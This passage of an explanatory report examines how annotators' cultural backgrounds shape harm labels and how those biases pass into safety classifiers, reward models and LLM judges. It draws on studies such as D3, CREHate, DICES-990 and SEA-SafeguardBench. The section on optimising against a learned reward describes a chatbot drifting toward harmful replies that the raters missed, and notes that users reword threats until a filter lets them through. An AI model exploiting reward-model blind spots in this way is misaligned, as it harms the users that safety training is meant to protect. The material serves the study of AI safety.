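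Participants in the Arab countries gave the highest ratings, 1.19 on average, followed by those in Latin America at 1.13. Participants in Oceania and in the group of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam gave the lowest, averaging 0.80 in both regions. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained when Davani and colleagues controlled separately for age, gender and socio-economic status. Giving half of the participants a definition of extremely offensive language narrowed the regional differences only a little.

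Regional averages also hide differences between countries. China averaged below 0.6, less than half the figure for Egypt, Brazil, India or Argentina. Two thirds of the Chinese participants were aged 30 to 50, a larger share than in any other country, so some of the gap may come from who took part. The regional differences remained when China was excluded.

Davani and colleagues then tried to explain the differences with a questionnaire about moral values, including how much a person cares about protecting others from physical and emotional damage (Care) and about avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination (Purity). They used a mediation analysis to test whether region predicts these values and whether the values account for part of the link between region and ratings. Of the six values, only Care and Purity did so significantly. The estimated indirect effects were small (−0.034 for Care and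 −0.007 for Purity), and because researchers can't assign moral values at random, another trait that varies with them could be responsible.

A person's own values predicted their ratings even within a country. Someone who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The coefficient for the country's average was larger, 0.27, but not statistically significant (p = 0.087). Davani and colleagues conclude that individual values matter more than national norms. But the study covered only 21 countries, so it had little power to detect an effect of national averages, and the larger coefficient is consistent with one.

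### How often majority labels differ

Developers usually train on one combined label per item, so the more practical measure for them is how often two countries' majority votes differ. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2024) measured this using CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts. Five annotators from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labeled each post "hate" or "non-hate".

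The majority labels of all five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, ranging from 83.7% for Australia and Britain to 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa. Some of this disagreement is not cultural. Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 annotations of each post, mixing the countries, and these groups agreed only 81% of the time. The average pair of countries disagrees about two percentage points more often than the mixed groups do, and Singapore and South Africa disagree seven points more often.

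Recruitment may explain part of the larger gap. Lee and colleagues recruited their Singaporean annotators through Tictag, a platform they used in no other country, and Singapore's labels differed most from the rest. If Tictag's workers were younger or less careful than the other annotators, that would produce the same pattern.

Still, local knowledge affected the labels. Lee and colleagues had collected 600 of the posts using keywords that people in four of the countries associated with hatred in their own society. Agreement was lower on these posts (76.2%) than on the 980 from an older, mostly North American collection (80.5%). Knowing the context doesn't always make annotators stricter. Most Australian and British annotators labelled a Singaporean complaint about the attitude of Malays as hate, but most Singaporean annotators did not. The outsiders may have recognised a prejudice that Singaporeans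 are used to, or misread a remark that Singaporeans understand better.

Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar (2025) found a much larger gap in *DIASAFETY-CC*, for which three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India relabelled 1,095 short chatbot exchanges. In the original labels, which Ajayi and colleagues attribute to Western annotators, 46% of the exchanges were unsafe. In the new labels, 88% were unsafe, and the two sets agreed on only 55% of the exchanges.

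Classifiers produced the original labels in two of the five categories, with people checking 200 samples, so the comparison is not purely cultural. But this cannot account for the whole gap, because the share of exchanges labelled unsafe rose even more in the other three categories, from 49% to 95%.

The rule for combining votes also made "unsafe" more likely, since three votes out of six were enough. Ajayi and colleagues trained the volunteers individually and gave them feedback on their reasons, which could have encouraged a shared reading of the guidelines. Many volunteers marked a polite reply unsafe because the chatbot had failed to object to an offensive prompt. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that some cultures value confronting bad behaviour over tactfully ignoring it. But the guidelines classed agreement with a toxic prompt as unsafe, so the volunteers may have read the failure to object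 as agreement. There were only six annotators, and four of them lived outside their country of birth, so it is hard to separate a national norm from an individual reading.

### What culture adds to age, gender and ethnicity

Two larger collections have many more annotators per item. In DICES-990, about 52 annotators from the United States and India labelled each of 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. DIVE, which is probably the dataset used in the image study by Wang and colleagues, has about 32 annotators per image. Its annotators lived in the United States or Britain but were born in 50 countries. The original analyses of both collections compared demographic groups rather than cultures.

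In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) wanted to separate the effect of culture from that of demographics such as age. An Indian and an American annotator may disagree because of their countries, but also because one is 22 and the other 50. Their search for suitable data returned 1,062 candidate records, but only eight datasets reported both demographics and some indication of where annotators came from. None balanced its annotators by culture and demographics together. The eight are D3, CREHate, DICES-990, DIVE, PRISM, the survey by Jiang and colleagues (called Severity in the re-analysis), CulturalFrames, which covers stereotypes in AI-generated images, and NLPositionality, which covers hate speech.

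Saakyan and colleagues grouped countries by culture using the Inglehart-Welzel map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The map places each country on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. Countries with similar positions and histories form zones, which don't always follow geography. The Philippines, for example, is in the "Latin America" zone.

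For graded ratings, the full model is

*Hᵢⱼ* = *β₀* + zone*ᵢ* + ethnicity*ᵢ* + age*ᵢ* + gender*ᵢ* + *uᵢ* + *vⱼ* + *εᵢⱼ*

where *Hᵢⱼ* is annotator *i*'s rating of item *j*. The constant *β₀* is the expected rating from a reference group, for example young men in the English-speaking zone. The next four terms raise or lower it according to the annotator's zone and demographics. The term *uᵢ* is the annotator's remaining personal strictness, *vⱼ* is how harmful annotators in general find the item, and *εᵢⱼ* is whatever is left over. For yes-or-no labels, a logistic version predicts the log-odds of "unsafe" instead.

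In D3, a version of the model with zones but no demographics gives an expected rating of 0.89 for the English-speaking zone. The expected rating is 0.30 higher in the African-Islamic zone, the strictest, and 0.19 lower in the Confucian zone, the most lenient. Personal strictness has a variance of 0.41 in this model. Two random annotators from the same zone therefore differ in strictness by about 0.7 points on average, which is more than the 0.49-point gap between the strictest and most lenient zones.

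To test whether culture matters beyond demographics, Saakyan and colleagues fitted the model with and without the zone term. They then checked whether the term improved the fit more than chance would and how much it reduced the variance of *uᵢ*:

| Dataset | Did the zones label the same items? | Reduction in annotator variance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | No | 18.5% | < 0.001 |
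| DICES-990 | Yes | 6.5% | 0.005 |
| D3 | Yes | 4.8% | < 0.001 |
| Severity | Yes | 3.2% | < 0.001 |
| NLPositionality | Not balanced | 2.1% | 0.271 |
| CREHate | Yes | 1.1% | 0.008 |
| PRISM | No | 1.1% | 0.012 |
| DIVE | Not balanced | None | 0.581 |

Adding the zone term improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, and the average reduction across all eight was 4.6%. CulturalFrames accounts for half of that average, which falls to 2.7% without it. Annotators in CulturalFrames rated only images made for their own country, so the zone term could partly reflect worse images for some countries. The four datasets in which annotators from every zone labelled the same items provide better evidence. All four show a significant effect, with an average reduction of 3.9%.

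Both failures have plausible explanations. In NLPositionality, 97% of the annotators came from one zone, which left very few from other zones for comparison. In DIVE, zone predicted ratings on its own but added nothing once the model included ethnicity. Ethnicity and country of birth overlap heavily among people living in Britain and the United States, so the model has little basis for separating their effects.

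The results also depend on how the groups are defined. When Saakyan and colleagues repeated the test with four broad quadrants of the map instead of zones, the effect in PRISM disappeared. In DIVE, culture predicted ratings on its own when they assigned zones by country of birth (p = 0.003) but not when they used nationality (p = 0.344).

This model would miss many blind spots even if the grouping were perfect, because its zone term moves all of a zone's ratings up or down together. If one zone is stricter than another about insults to religion but more lenient by the same amount about threats to women, the differences cancel and the zone term is zero. Finding such cases requires comparing the zones' ratings item by item.

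### Items that only one group calls unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues devised a cultural sensitivity score, which estimates the probability that people from one quadrant of the map consider an item unsafe while people from all the others consider it safe. Quadrant I combines secular with self-expression values, II secular with survival values, III traditional with survival values, and IV traditional with self-expression values.

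The calculation starts by counting each quadrant's votes. On graded scales, any rating above "completely safe" generally counts as unsafe. A quadrant needs at least three votes on the item, and its voters may not all share the same gender or age group. In DIVE and Severity, they may not all share the same ethnicity either. If *k* of *n* voters say unsafe, the method describes the share *θ* of the whole quadrant that would say so with the distribution

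*θ* ~ Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*)

This treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the votes arrive. The probability that a majority of quadrant *q* would call the item unsafe is then *H_q* = P(*θ* > 0.5), and the score is

*S_q* = *H_q* × the product of (1 − *H*) over the other quadrants with enough votes

One comment in D3 asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need "to wise up". None of the eight annotators in quadrant I considered it unsafe, but all five in quadrant IV did:

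| Quadrant | Unsafe votes | Distribution of *θ* | Probability that a majority says unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 of 8 | Beta(1, 9) | 0.5⁹ ≈ 0.002 |
| IV | 5 of 5 | Beta(6, 1) | 1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.984 |

The score for quadrant IV is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98. Saakyan and colleagues call an item culturally sensitive if its score exceeds 0.5 for exactly one quadrant, so this comment qualifies.

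Across the datasets, roughly 10% of items qualified. CulturalFrames and PRISM are missing from the count because different quadrants did not label the same items there. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the average to about 3%:

| Dataset | Items with enough votes | Sensitive at 0.5 | Sensitive at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 887 | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| DICES-990 | 990 | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| CREHate | 1,562 | 11.1% | 2.6% |
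| NLPositionality | 9 | 11.1% | 0% |
| D3 | 4,453 | 10.9% | 3.4% |
| Severity | 66 | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Small groups help to explain the drop. With three voters in each of two quadrants, the possible scores include:

| Unsafe votes in one quadrant | Unsafe votes in the other | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.47 |
| 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.64 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.64 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.88 |

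Two unsafe votes out of three can therefore be enough to flag an item at the lower threshold, but never at 0.7, because the quadrant's own probability is only 0.69.

Chance alone can also flag items. Suppose culture makes no difference and every annotator has the same 30% probability of calling an item unsafe. With three voters in each of two quadrants, the method would still flag the item 17% of the time. The rate would be 22% if that probability were 50%, and 4% if it were 10%. Most quadrants in these datasets have more voters, which reduces the problem for all but evenly divided items. Saakyan and colleagues varied only the thresholds, but shuffling the annotators among quadrants and recounting the flags would show how many to expect by chance. DICES-990, with the most voters per item of the larger datasets, keeps the largest share of its flags at a threshold of 0.7, which suggests that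 many of them reflect real differences.

The 10% is a share of all items with enough votes. Saakyan and colleagues' conclusion describes it as the share of unsafe items that a culturally narrow pool would miss, but that share can be much larger. In DICES-990, a majority of the Indian quadrant probably considered 223 conversations unsafe, and 107 of these were flagged as sensitive because the American quadrant probably considered them safe. A team of Americans would have missed at least 48% of the conversations that Indian annotators found unsafe. A team of Indians would have missed at least 23 of the 127 conversations (18%) that American annotators found unsafe. The share was smaller in D3, which covers all four quadrants. Of the 2,646 comments that quadrant III considered unsafe, 289 (11%) were flagged as unsafe to that quadrant alone.

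Whether these are errors depends on what the labels are for. Saakyan and colleagues count an item as a false negative whenever leaving out one quadrant would turn its label from unsafe to safe. This makes sense if the developer wants to protect every group from content it finds harmful. For a newspaper that wants to allow criticism of churches, the five annotators in quadrant IV raised a false alarm. The more secular quadrants are sometimes stricter. In CREHate, 11 of 15 annotators in quadrant I labelled a post praising Uganda for fighting homosexuality as hate, compared with one of five in quadrant II. Saakyan and colleagues also warn that always siding with the group that says "unsafe" could lead to censorship and needless refusals.

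### Countries, crowd workers and individuals

All of these studies use countries to represent cultures, which is crude. Lee and colleagues point out that Singapore alone has Chinese, Malay and Indian communities, whose labels they did not compare. Grouping countries by quadrant of the Inglehart-Welzel map is cruder still. The map's two axes explain over 70% of the variation in values between countries, but that figure is based on national averages and leaves out variation within countries. A quadrant can also combine countries as different as those of the Confucian and Orthodox European zones, so the rest of the quadrant can outvote a minority that recognises a harm.

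Crowd workers also differ from their compatriots. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who reported a high level of English, and 74% of their Ghanaian participants were aged 18 to 30, compared with 13% of the Japanese. People who read English comfortably may have absorbed some of the norms of English-language websites, in which case the study understates the differences between whole populations. They may also differ from their neighbours in education or wealth, and the effects of that are harder to predict. Davani and colleagues say they wanted to reproduce the way companies collect labels, and companies hire the same kind of people. The sample suits that purpose, but it is much weaker evidence of what Ghanaians or Japanese people in general consider offensive.

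The percentages also depend on which items researchers chose. They filled these datasets with divisive comments, suspected hate speech and attempts to provoke chatbots. The share of culturally sensitive items would probably be lower on an ordinary comment page, where most remarks are harmless to everyone.

Ratings of offensiveness differ far more between individuals than between countries. In D3, Davani and colleagues attribute 39.5% of the variance in ratings to differences between individuals, 2.9% to countries and 0.7% to regions. A person's own values are a better guide to what they will find offensive than their nationality is.

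For a developer who averages labels, however, the smaller component can matter more, because averaging doesn't remove a difference that a whole country shares. With *n* annotators from one country, individual strictness contributes 39.5/*n* to the variance of the average, while country and region together still contribute 3.6. The two contributions are equal at about 11 annotators. A company that collects 30 labels per comment from a single country reduces the individual contribution to 1.3, so most of the remaining error in strictness comes from its choice of country.

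## How label bias enters a trained harm function

The newspaper company now trains a model on its labels. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a formula that measures how far its scores are from the labels. With the two most common losses, the score that minimizes the loss for a comment is the average label from the annotator pool, whether or not the pool is right.

### Why the model learns the pool's average

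Take a single comment. *Y* is a label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), *m* is the share of the pool who would call the comment harmful, and *f* is the model's score. The expected squared loss has two parts:

E[(*Y* − *f*)²] = *m*(1 − *m*) + (*m* − *f*)²

The part *m*(1 − *m*) comes from disagreement among annotators, and no choice of *f* can change it. The other part is zero when *f* = *m*. Most classifiers use log loss instead, which on average equals

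−*m* log *f* − (1 − *m*) log(1 − *f*)

The slope of this expression is (*f* − *m*) / [*f*(1 − *f*)]. It is negative below *m* and positive above it, so the minimum is again at *f* = *m*.

The target appears in neither formula, so the model also learns any error that the pool shares.

Suppose 90% of the annotators come from population A, whose members call the remark about the brothers harmful with probability 0.1. The other 10% come from population B, where the probability is 0.8. The average label is

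*m* = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17

If the company wants the score to reflect B's view, because people in B know what such remarks lead to, the right score is 0.80. Collecting more labels doesn't bring the model any closer:

| Labels collected | Where the average falls 95% of the time | Distance from 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 to 0.24 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 to 0.19 | 0.61 to 0.65 |
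| 10,000 | 0.16 to 0.18 | 0.62 to 0.64 |

No real comment gets 10,000 labels. A model learns from many similar comments, so *m* is an average over all the comments the model treats alike. Occasional careless mistakes still leave harmful comments with clearly higher scores than harmless ones. But if annotators regularly overlook threats that mention relatives, the model can learn to score those threats too low.

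Averaging also removes information about who disagreed. A crude joke that 17% of people in each population call harmful gets the same score as the remark about the brothers.

### Majority votes and larger panels

Many developers take a majority vote before training. An annotator drawn at random from this pool says "harmful" with probability 0.17, so the probability that at least three of five do so is

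10 × 0.17³ × 0.83² + 5 × 0.17⁴ × 0.83 + 0.17⁵ ≈ 0.037

A larger panel makes this worse:

| Annotators per comment | Probability that the majority says "harmful" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 3 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 3.7% |
| 11 | 0.5% |
| 21 | 0.02% |

Larger panels move the vote towards whatever more than half of the pool believes. They would help here only if B supplied more than 57% of the annotators, because the average label passes 0.5 at that share.

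A model trained on the majority votes of five annotators gives such comments a score of about 0.04, compared with 0.17 for a model trained on the individual labels. Both scores are far below the company's removal threshold of 0.7, but with the second model the company could at least send every comment scoring above 0.15 to a moderator.

### Pairwise comparisons

Reward models for chatbots usually learn from comparisons, in which an annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard Bradley-Terry model gives each reply a score *r* and assumes that

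P(annotator prefers *a* to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp[*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)])

Training minimises the log loss on the annotators' choices, so for a single pair of replies, *a* and *b*, the learned score of *a* minus that of *b* is log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the share of the pool that prefers *a*. Suppose the pool is 90% group A and 10% group B, and 10% of A and 80% of B prefer a cautious reply to a careless one. Then *p* is 0.17, and the cautious reply scores about 1.6 lower.

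With more than two replies, the scores have to fit all the comparisons at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the resulting order matches the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often voters prefer them to their rivals:

BC(*a*) = the average, over the alternatives *b*, of P(annotator prefers *a* to *b*)

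The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can give any reply any score. At the minimum of the loss, each reply's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, apart from a small adjustment that keeps the scores finite. A reply with a higher score has more predicted wins, so ranking replies by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins.

Comparisons don't record how strongly anyone feels. Imagine that a woman who has left her husband asks a chatbot whether to give her brothers her new address. The same pool compares three replies, and the values below say how good each reply is for the people in each group:

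| Reply | Value to A (90%) | Value to B (10%) | Average value | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They're family, so tell them" | 5 | −50 | −0.5 | 0.90 |
| "First find out whether any of them has threatened you" | 4 | 10 | 4.6 | 0.55 |
| "I can't help with family matters" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The reward model ranks the first reply highest, although that reply has the lowest average value. A's mild preference outweighs B's fear because A has nine times as many annotators.

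The Borda count can treat a minority better than a majority vote does. If B made up more than a third of the pool, the cautious reply would come first, even if most annotators preferred the careless one. This happens only if the refusal is also an option, because B ranks the careless reply below it. With only the cautious and careless replies, B would need to be more than half of the pool.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that least-squares regression on numerical ratings would recover the average value, which here favours the cautious reply. But they warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Annotators also use rating scales differently. No algorithm can always recover average values from anonymous comparisons alone, however many there are. But the Borda count ranks replies correctly when disagreement is random noise that affects every reply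 in the same way.

They tested the effect of pooling on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators compared replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The hidden difference here was the annotators' instructions and not their culture, but the mathematics is the same. Each reward model then scored a harmful and a safe reply to prompts designed to trick chatbots:

| Comparisons used for training | Scored the harmful reply higher | Agreed with annotators on which reply was more helpful |
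|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models to predict a range of values for each reply. Judging replies by the pessimistic end of that range reduced the 25.1% figure to 13.4% in the better of two versions. The method relies on conflicts between annotators' comparisons, so it cannot detect a blind spot that the whole pool shares.

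### Optimising against the learned function

So far the model has only scored text that already exists. When developers train a chatbot against a reward model, the chatbot produces new text and shifts towards whatever scores well, including harmful replies that the reward model mistakes for safe ones. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that this kind of training approximates:

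P_new(*y*) = P_old(*y*) × exp(*β* × *r*(*y*)) / *Z*

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward for reply *y*, *β* is the strength of the optimisation, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a chatbot starts out giving three kinds of reply. Safe replies make up 95% and get a reward of 1. Another 4% are harmful in ways that the annotators recognised, and get −1. The last 1% are harmful in ways that the annotators missed, and get 2 because they do more of what the user asked and are not penalised.

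| Strength *β* | Recognised harm | Harm in the blind spot | All harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 5 | less than 0.001% | 61% | 61% |

This chatbot becomes safer with light training but much more dangerous with stronger training. A developer who measured harm with the same reward model would see only the recognised harm column, which improves with each row.

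The result holds only if harmful replies in the blind spot get higher reward than safe ones. If they got lower reward, training would make them rarer too. A user who wants help with something harmful will often prefer the reply that helps, so some of these replies probably get higher reward.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a forum dialogue, discusses the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human ratings contain "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", which a good learner will reproduce. One participant asks why a slightly wrong reward model should be catastrophic. The other answers that a small error everywhere is tolerable, but that an optimiser will exploit a large error anywhere it can reach. The first suggests that a trillion examples might make the model accurate in every aspect that matters. More examples could help with situations that nobody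 has labelled yet, but not with a blind spot shared by the raters, because the additional labels would contain the same error.

Users put similar pressure on comment filters. When a filter removes someone's open threats, they can try other wording until something stays up, without needing to know why it works.

### Dialect bias in hate speech detection

The best-known evidence that models pick up their annotators' errors concerns text wrongly flagged as harmful. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that markers of African American English were correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect or written by someone who identified as African American.

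In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. All five classifiers labeled tweets in African American English as abusive more often than tweets in Standard American English. This alone doesn't prove that the labels in the datasets were wrong, because the two groups of tweets may have differed in content as well as dialect.

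Sap and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment that changed only what annotators knew. Annotators who learned a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts. At least part of the error therefore came from the annotators.

Sap's later study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), examined which annotators were responsible for this bias. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, so they raised more false alarms and also missed more harms. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, annotators' race did not affect their ratings of posts in African American English. Balancing the annotator pool by race alone might therefore not have removed this bias.

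### Models fine-tuned on different groups' ratings

A more direct test is to train copies of the same model on different groups' feedback and compare the results. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings of chatbot replies from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The replies were all about gender and came from a model without safety training. Men rated them 18% less toxic than women did.

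Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time, scored the new replies:

| Feedback compared | Quality measured | Difference between the resulting models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
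| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant but small. Fine-tuning on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning, about seven times the difference between using women's and men's feedback. The experiment shows that a group's judgements carry over into a model, but it doesn't measure the effect of culture, because Ali and colleagues didn't train separate models on American and German ratings.

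They also compared ways of combining ratings:

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating per reply | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One annotator's rating per reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Majority voting probably discards useful information. Keeping every rating could beat it because the model gets about three times as many examples, but averaging leaves one rating per reply, as voting does, and performs nearly as well as keeping them all. The poor result for full agreement is harder to interpret because annotators disagreed on 85% of the replies, so this method left only about 260 of the 1,761 for training.

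### Safety filters and Southeast Asian taboos

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tests safety filters and general language models on harms specific to seven Southeast Asian countries. One part uses general prompts from existing English tests. For another part, native speakers wrote clearly safe and clearly harmful prompts about local topics such as festivals and public figures. The prompts in the last part request content about things people should not do in each country, such as an article presenting a local taboo as good manners.

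The scores below are for English versions of the prompts. They measure how well a model ranks harmful prompts above safe ones, with 100 as the maximum:

| Model | General prompts | Local topics, clear intent | Local taboos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 98.9 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.0 |
| LlamaGuard-3 (8B) | 93.9 | 97.3 | 56.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 95.3 | 45.5 |

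On average, the models scored about 36 points lower on taboos than on general prompts. The drop was the same size in English as in the local languages, so poor translation can't explain it. The models also did well on local topics when the intent was clear, so unfamiliar names were not the problem either. Qwen3Guard showed the drop despite being trained on 1.19 million labelled items.

Part of the drop comes from the measure, which gives lower scores when harmful items are rarer, even if a filter is equally good. Four annotators labelled each taboo item, and Tasawong and colleagues classed an item as "sensitive" when there was no clear majority. They counted sensitive prompts as safe, which made harmful prompts rarer. For the chatbot's replies, they counted sensitive items as harmful, and scores still fell by about 21 points.

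LlamaGuard-3 misclassified over 99% of the cases in which a safe prompt led to a harmful reply, often by calling both safe. Tasawong and colleagues also examined three models' confidence on the sensitive items, and all three often rated them as clearly safe or clearly harmful. A model that had learned the average label would give many of these items a score near the middle. Training on majority votes would produce this pattern of confident ratings, although neural networks can be overconfident for other reasons.

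The filters may have failed because they were trained on too little text about Southeast Asia, rather than because of their annotators. When Tasawong and colleagues told three general language models to consider local norms, the score on taboo prompts in local languages rose by 7.3 points for a version of Gemma with extra training on Southeast Asian text, but fell by 2.7 points for Llama 3.3 and 1.5 for GPT-4o. The Gemma version had received no safety training for the region, so general knowledge of a culture can help a model recognise harms there.

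### What the starting model contributes

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which has already absorbed values from its training text. Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, asking each to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based models tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while the Llama-based models gave relatively more weight to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom". The difference also appeared between two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preferences.

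Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models to test whether more data would remove the difference. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped shrinking. With roughly 100,000 or more comparisons from another dataset, the gap between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared, but models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. In another developer's models, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because the training method was designed to preserve more of the starting model.

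These results limit the derivation above, which assumed unlimited data. Where labels are scarce, a harm function can depend as much on its starting model as on its annotators. A company could recruit a better pool of annotators and still see some of the old errors return. But single-word answers are very different from judgements of harm, and nobody has shown that the same number of comparisons would be enough for harm judgements.

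*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured how closely seven reward models matched the answers that 60 demographic groups gave to American opinion surveys. Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was similar across models (average correlation 0.67). The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. In separate tests, some models also preferred stereotyped answers, such as assuming that a Muslim rather than a Christian had planted a bomb when the text gave no evidence either way.

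Other models favour different groups. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, asked volunteers from 87 countries to judge everyday behaviour and possible hate speech. GPT-4's judgements of behaviour correlated at 0.74 with those of people who grew up in English-speaking countries, and at 0.47 with those of people who had lived longest in countries of the African-Islamic zone. The comparison is uneven, because each item had about 28 labels from the English-speaking group and only about one from the African-Islamic group. Averaging more labels reduces noise, which raises the correlation. But the correlation for the Confucian zone was also 0.74, with fewer than two labels per item, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

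### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to produce harm labels for training other models. In *StereoTales* (2026), Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues had 23 language models write stories in ten languages, then looked in the stories for stereotyped social associations, such as poor characters being uneducated. They asked 247 people in the UK and the same 23 models how harmful each association was.

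The models' ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.64. The models rated associations about income, education, employment, religion and immigration as less harmful than the human panel did, and associations about gender as more harmful. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that safety training has focused on the kinds of bias that get the most attention. But the panel came only from Britain, so these are differences from British opinion, and people elsewhere might agree with the models on some of them.

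The models also tended to disagree with the panel on the same associations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemma 4 31B each agreed with the panel on 85% of associations when sorting them into harmful and benign. If their disagreements with the panel were independent, the two models would agree with each other on about 75% of associations (0.85² + 0.15²), but they agreed on 93%. Since there were only two possible answers, both models must have disagreed with the panel on about 11.5% of associations, roughly three quarters of each model's disagreements. Some of these could be mistakes by the panel, which gave each association only about eight ratings.

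A second model used as a judge would therefore catch few of the first model's departures. Models are also poor at checking their own writing, because they underrated harm most for the attributes they produced the most stereotypes about.

### Checks that miss the problem

Developers usually test a harm function on labels they set aside before training. If these come from the same pool, they contain the same errors. Suppose the company's model calls every veiled family threat harmless, and the company tests it on majority votes of five:

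| Who labelled the test set | Measured accuracy on veiled threats |
|---|---|
| The original pool, 90% from A | 96.3% |
| Population B only | 5.8% |

Even with B's labels, the problem could be easy to miss in an overall accuracy figure. If veiled threats make up 1% of comments, switching to B's labels for them lowers total accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. To notice the problem, the company would have to report accuracy on veiled threats separately, which requires already suspecting a problem there.

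Calibration doesn't help either, because a model that gives such comments a score of 0.17 is perfectly calibrated to a pool in which 17% of the labels are "harmful". Public benchmarks have the same limitation when their labels come from people with similar views. Elle notes that reward models reach over 95% accuracy on a standard benchmark and can still favour some groups' opinions over others'.

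Some methods search the training data for bad labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each label increased a reward model's error on a separate validation set. Human reviewers judged that 47 of 100 labels flagged this way in real helpfulness data were wrong. The method depends on the validation set, which Min and colleagues built to be free of the bias they were looking for. To find annotators who favoured long answers, for example, they used 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was short.

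Nobody can build such a set for a blind spot they don't know about. If the newspaper company used validation labels from its original pool, the method would tend to flag the labels from B that call the remark about the brothers a threat, because training on those labels makes the model agree less with the pool. Deleting those labels would improve the measured accuracy but remove the only evidence of the error.

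## Collecting harm labels from several populations

If population A overlooks veiled family threats, the newspaper company needs to recruit labellers who recognise them. Even then, a poor choice of comments, instructions or quality checks can reintroduce A's error.

### Choosing populations and recruiting annotators

The company first chooses its target population, which here is everyone the comments could harm. It then divides that population into strata, which are groups it recruits from separately. Saakyan and colleagues recommend strata that combine cultural quadrant with age, gender and ethnicity.

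Recruiters also need a rule for deciding who belongs to which population. Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of birth or longest residence. A person may have moved to their current country recently, and workers with two nationalities may report the one that earns them more. For CREHate, Lee and colleagues accepted only people who were nationals and residents of the country and had spent most of their lives there. They balanced the annotators by gender but let other characteristics vary, and the national groups came out very different:

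| | Australia | Britain | US | Singapore | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 to 29 | 52% | 28% | 3% | 60% | 73% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 67% | 61% | 47% | 68% | 54% |

More than half of the American annotators were 40 or older, so some of the difference between American and South African labels may be generational.

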